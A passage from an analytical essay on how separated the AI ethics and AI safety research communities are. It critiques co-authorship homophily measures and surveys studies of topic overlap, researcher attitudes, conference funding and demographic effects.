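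Measured homophily can change a great deal depending on how mixed authors are counted. For example, adding a ninth researcher who is mixed and has written with all the others would bring the small network to 20 ties. If the newcomer's eight ties count as crossing between categories, homophily falls to 50%. If those ties are left out, it stays at 83%, even though the original eight researchers now share a co-author. If the newcomer counts as a safety researcher, it is 70%.

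Roytburg and Miller don't say which of these methods they used, but their figures imply that they assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, presumably whichever side more of the author's keywords matched. Their three percentages fit together only if every tie is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, so they must have either assigned mixed authors to a side or dropped them. Dropping them would have produced homophily of exactly 100%, not the reported 83.1%, because an author with only safety papers in the collection can't have written any of them with an author who has only ethics papers.

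The figure is therefore more accurately the share of collaborations between authors who lean towards the same field, many of whom have also worked on the other. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Every collaboration across the two fields includes at least one author who has worked on both.

A further problem is that the labels depend partly on the ties. A joint paper's keywords count towards both authors' labels, which makes the labels more alike. Suppose two authors have three papers each, one of them joint, and every paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics. If the joint paper is about safety, each author is labelled as safety unless both of their other papers are about ethics, a one-in-four chance. Their labels will then match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even if neither cared what the other worked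 on.

Shuffling the authors' labels ignores this effect and so sets the chance level too low. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels, keep each paper's list of authors, and then work out the authors' labels again. Homophily would probably still be higher than chance, but the gap would be smaller than the current one between 83% and 50%.

Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, in which a link joins two papers that share an author. It looks less divided, with 71.2% of links joining papers from the same field. Of the links that involve a safety paper, 46.5% lead to another safety paper and the rest lead to an ethics paper. Every link between a safety paper and an ethics paper comes from someone who worked on both. But these figures give prolific authors a lot of weight, since an author with 20 papers creates 190 links and an author with two creates one. Roytburg and Miller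 may therefore be right that a fairly small group connects the two literatures.

### Distance and brokers

Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors they could connect within a given number of steps, where each step is one co-authorship tie. Two people who have never written together but share a co-author are two steps apart.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
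|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one ethics author and one safety author were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. They present the shortfall as a sign that something impedes collaboration between the fields. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, and that probably doesn't mean ethics researchers are more estranged from each other than from safety researchers. Ethics researchers may work in smaller groups with fewer shared co-authors.

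Pairs within a group averaged 19.3%, also below 21.5%, so a division between the groups can't explain the whole shortfall. One possible reason is that authors with many papers are more likely to be mixed. Shuffling gives some of these well-connected people a safety or ethics label, which makes both groups look better connected than they are. The gap between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair is only 2.4 percentage points at five steps and one point at seven steps, where it is small enough to be chance.

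The paths between the groups tend to run through a few brokers, researchers whose ties connect two groups that would otherwise be poorly connected. If one safety researcher in the small network had both crossing ties, every path between the groups would go through that person. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors ran through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people.

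Those same authors carried 52.9% of the paths when the labels were shuffled, so the concentration is weak evidence that the link between the two communities is fragile. Most of it comes from the general shape of the network. A few people have very many co-authors, and the shortest path between almost any two researchers goes through them, whatever either one studies. The top 5% carried 88.1% of the paths with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones.

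Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors from the network. After they removed 100, the top 1% no longer carried any paths, as expected, since they had removed twice as many people as the top 1% contains. The same thing happened with shuffled labels. After they removed 200, the share of paths carried by the top 5% had fallen by 37 percentage points with the real labels, 39 with shuffled labels, and 59 in networks where they had also reconnected the ties at random. On this measure, the real network was no more fragile than the artificial ones.

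Removing 400 well-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so these authors account for more than their share of the collaboration between fields. But 400 authors is almost 9% of the network. Roytburg and Miller wrote in the abstract of their December 2025 version that removing even a small number of authors or papers dramatically increases segregation. They left this claim out of the abstract of the version published in July 2026.

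### Shared problems, different reasons

A lack of joint papers needs explaining only if the two fields have something in common. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for common ground in their 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. One of them read each title and abstract and gave the paper up to three categories from long lists of risks and remedies. To find overlaps, they allowed ethics papers to receive categories from the safety list, and vice versa.

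They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including systems whose workings nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two fields often study the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of AI decisions mainly so that someone can be held responsible when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. When a system is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers worry that it will perform worse, and ethics researchers ask whether it will become less fair.

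The fields also differ in their methods. Safety researchers almost never involve the people a system affects in designing it, which is common in ethics research. Monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble is an established subject in AI safety, but ethics researchers did not do this in the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used broad categories, and a single annotator applied them, so another annotator might have found more or less overlap.

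Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to represent each abstract's meaning as a list of numbers, and measured how similar the two collections were. The similarity has grown over time, mostly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. This could mean that safety researchers are taking up ethical questions, or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, that more people now write with AI, which makes abstracts on every subject sound alike.

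Conferences are changing too. The AIES call for papers, *CFP 2026* (2026), lists "control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" among its topics, close to fairness and bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who classified papers by venue, would count a paper on scalable oversight published there as ethics, while Roytburg and Miller, who used keywords, would probably count it as safety. As more such papers appear, the measured distance between the fields will depend more on which definition a researcher picks.

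### Four ways of dealing with the division

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways people deal with the tension between AI ethics and AI safety. Some try to discredit the other side (radical confrontation), and some avoid its arguments (disengagement). Others share conferences and committees with the other side but pursue separate agendas (compartmentalized coexistence), which can lead one field to reinvent ideas the other already has. Others state their disagreements openly and look for work they can do together anyway (critical bridging).

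Bridging might involve workshops where opponents argue under agreed rules, or joint red-teaming, in which people from both fields attack the same system to find its weaknesses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour starting with shared problems and leave reconciling communities or moral outlooks to others. They accept that some disagreements will remain and that confrontation may sometimes be more useful, for example when a compromise would help a company look responsible without changing what it does.

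Most of these modes look the same in co-authorship records. Two researchers will have no joint papers whether they despise each other, have never thought about each other, or politely sit on separate panels. A joint paper doesn't prove bridging either, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a project with separate fairness and alignment parts as coexistence. The 83.1% figure is therefore little help in estimating how much of the separation involves confrontation, which gets most of the publicity.

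### What researchers say about working together

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, mainly about studies with human participants, but also asked how often they worked across disciplines. Technical researchers did so less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers, and the differences were statistically significant. Bo and colleagues see this as a sign that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics.

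That is plausible, but "technical" and "safety" aren't the same thing. AI ethics includes technical researchers who prove theorems about fair algorithms, and AI safety includes governance researchers who draft policy on catastrophic risk. Technical researchers may also need other disciplines less. A researcher can improve a robustness test without a lawyer's help, but would struggle to study how courts use risk scores without it.

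Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area. Like the large share of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network, this suggests that people who work in only one area are in the minority. But the areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative, so a person could choose two and still work only on AI safety. Most respondents also came through a conference meant to bring the fields together, which probably attracts people with broad interests.

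In the interviews, the obstacles to collaboration were more about finding and understanding people than disliking them. One philosopher thought the methods differed but "the mental structure is the same". A sociotechnical researcher wanted social scientists to approach the AI safety community instead of waiting for an invitation. The same researcher wanted the fields to keep their differences but discuss them without an immediate "I hate this" or "I love this". The interviewees had volunteered, so people who hate the other field's work were probably less likely to take part.

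### The IASEAI conference

The IASEAI conference, where Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents, is the most direct attempt to bring both communities together. It was first held in Paris in 2025. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of AI, opened it by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all. Geoffrey Hinton also spoke, as did Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots". The second conference, in February 2026, drew more than 800 people, with researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026). DFKI's *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a workshop there on collaboration between disciplines.

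Some of the money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, gave the association $1.85 million for general support, according to its grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025). It gave another $1.95 million in July 2026, according to a second notice with the same title (2026). Mitchell had publicly objected to the pause letter, so her appearance suggests that people can disagree with a funder and still take part in an event it supports. But the grants also help explain why one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees felt that the safety groups had the money and presence there.

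Meeting at the same conference may not be enough to start a joint project. Roytburg and Miller note that calls for papers, including IASEAI's own, still tend to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They propose joint tracks and workshops that would require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also suggest a shared benchmark that would test whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups of people fairly. Such rules would produce more joint papers, though some teams might add a co-author only to meet the requirement.

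### Subject matter, demographics or identity

Subject matter is the simplest explanation for the separation. People write papers with others who know the same methods and literature, so every specialism is somewhat closed. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with random ones but not with other pairs of neighbouring fields. If computer vision and speech recognition, whose researchers have no well-known quarrel, had homophily of about 83% on the same measure, there would be little reason to attribute the separation to hostility.

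Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that many people in the two fields study related problems, which counts against subject matter as the full explanation for the separation between them. A better test would combine the two approaches by taking pairs of papers with equally similar abstracts and checking whether pairs with one ethics paper and one safety paper are less likely to share an author than pairs from the same field. A large difference would suggest that something besides topic keeps the fields apart.

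Demographics could be part of the explanation, because people often work with others like themselves. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, studied this among 5,670 computer science faculty at American universities that grant doctorates. They inferred race and gender from names and photographs, and their labels matched people's own survey answers 92% of the time for race and 98% for gender. They shuffled the labels across the co-authorship network to see what chance would produce. Shuffling suits their question better than Roytburg and Miller's, because co-writing a paper doesn't change an author's race or gender.

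Barnes and colleagues found that White, East Asian and Indian researchers wrote with members of their own group more often than chance would predict, as did Middle Eastern and North African researchers. They found no clear effect for Black, Latinx or Southeast Asian researchers, but there may have been too few of them to detect one. They found no such tendency by gender among men or women, although some earlier studies had found one among men.

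Gender could not explain much of the separation even if researchers wrote only with people of their own gender. Women make up 9% of AI safety and 35% of AI ethics in the counts with the widest gap. If the two communities had those shares and were the same size, and everyone chose co-authors at random from their own gender, about 55% of ties would stay inside a community, compared with 50% if gender made no difference and the 83% observed.

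Race might matter more, since Barnes and colleagues did find racial homophily, but there are no good figures on the racial makeup of either community to repeat the calculation with. Their sample of faculty also leaves out most people at companies and non-profits, who do much of the work in AI safety, and the lawyers and sociologists who do much of the work in AI ethics. And two collaborators of the same race may have met because they shared a first language or attended the same university, not because they preferred to work with someone of their own race.

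Institutions could also separate the two communities. Barnes and colleagues found that a department's prestige closely tracked how central its members were in the network, and that researchers at top departments were tightly connected to each other. If ethics and safety researchers work in different places, many potential partners will never meet. This problem is easier to fix than hostility. In simulations, Barnes and colleagues gave researchers from minoritized racial groups at lower-ranked universities one new co-author at a top department, which noticeably shortened their paths to everyone else in the network. They suggest fellowships to pay for such projects, and a funder could use the same idea to pair ethics and safety researchers.

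### Why hostility is so hard to isolate

Hostility might still explain some of the missing joint papers, but none of these researchers measured it. Roytburg and Miller have data on who wrote with whom, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh on what people wrote about, and Barnes and colleagues on people's likely race and gender. Bo and colleagues asked about lack of collaborators and impact on careers, but not about dislike of the other community. Attributing the separation to hostility would require ruling out every other cause and assuming that hostility explains the rest.

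Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers using observational data generally can't separate three processes without strong assumptions: people form ties with others who are already like them, they influence those they have ties with, and their own traits affect what they do. For example, two co-authors who both write about extinction may have teamed up because they shared the concern, or one may have persuaded the other.

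Circumstances can also act on both people at once. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. A researcher who leaves a university fairness group for an AI company may stop writing with ethics researchers and start using safety keywords in the same year. In the network this looks like changing sides, but the new job could explain all of it. Collecting enough detail about people to rule out such explanations is expensive and, according to the same article, generally impossible unless researchers have a great deal of control over how they gather the data.

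Roytburg and Miller report a single network covering 2020 to 2025, so readers can't see whether collaboration changed after the open letters of 2023. A yearly count of first-time partnerships between the fields would show this. But ChatGPT came out only four months before the first of those letters and changed what almost everyone in AI was working on, so either ChatGPT or the letters could have caused a fall in partnerships.

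An experiment would avoid most of these problems. The organisers of a conference like IASEAI could ask attendees beforehand what they think of the other community, then seat them at random for a day of joint work and record who later publishes together. If people with a low opinion of the other community were as likely as other attendees to publish with the partners they were seated with, lack of contact would matter more than dislike. If they were less likely to, dislike would be a more likely cause, although people who dislike a community may also be less interested in its topics.

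Even severe hostility might prevent few joint papers, because most people who attack each other in public would never have worked together anyway. It is more likely to prevent collaboration between people who took no part in the quarrel and study nearly the same thing, such as an ethics researcher and a safety researcher who both want to know why a model refused a request. In the publication record, such a pair looks the same as any other two authors who have never written a paper together.
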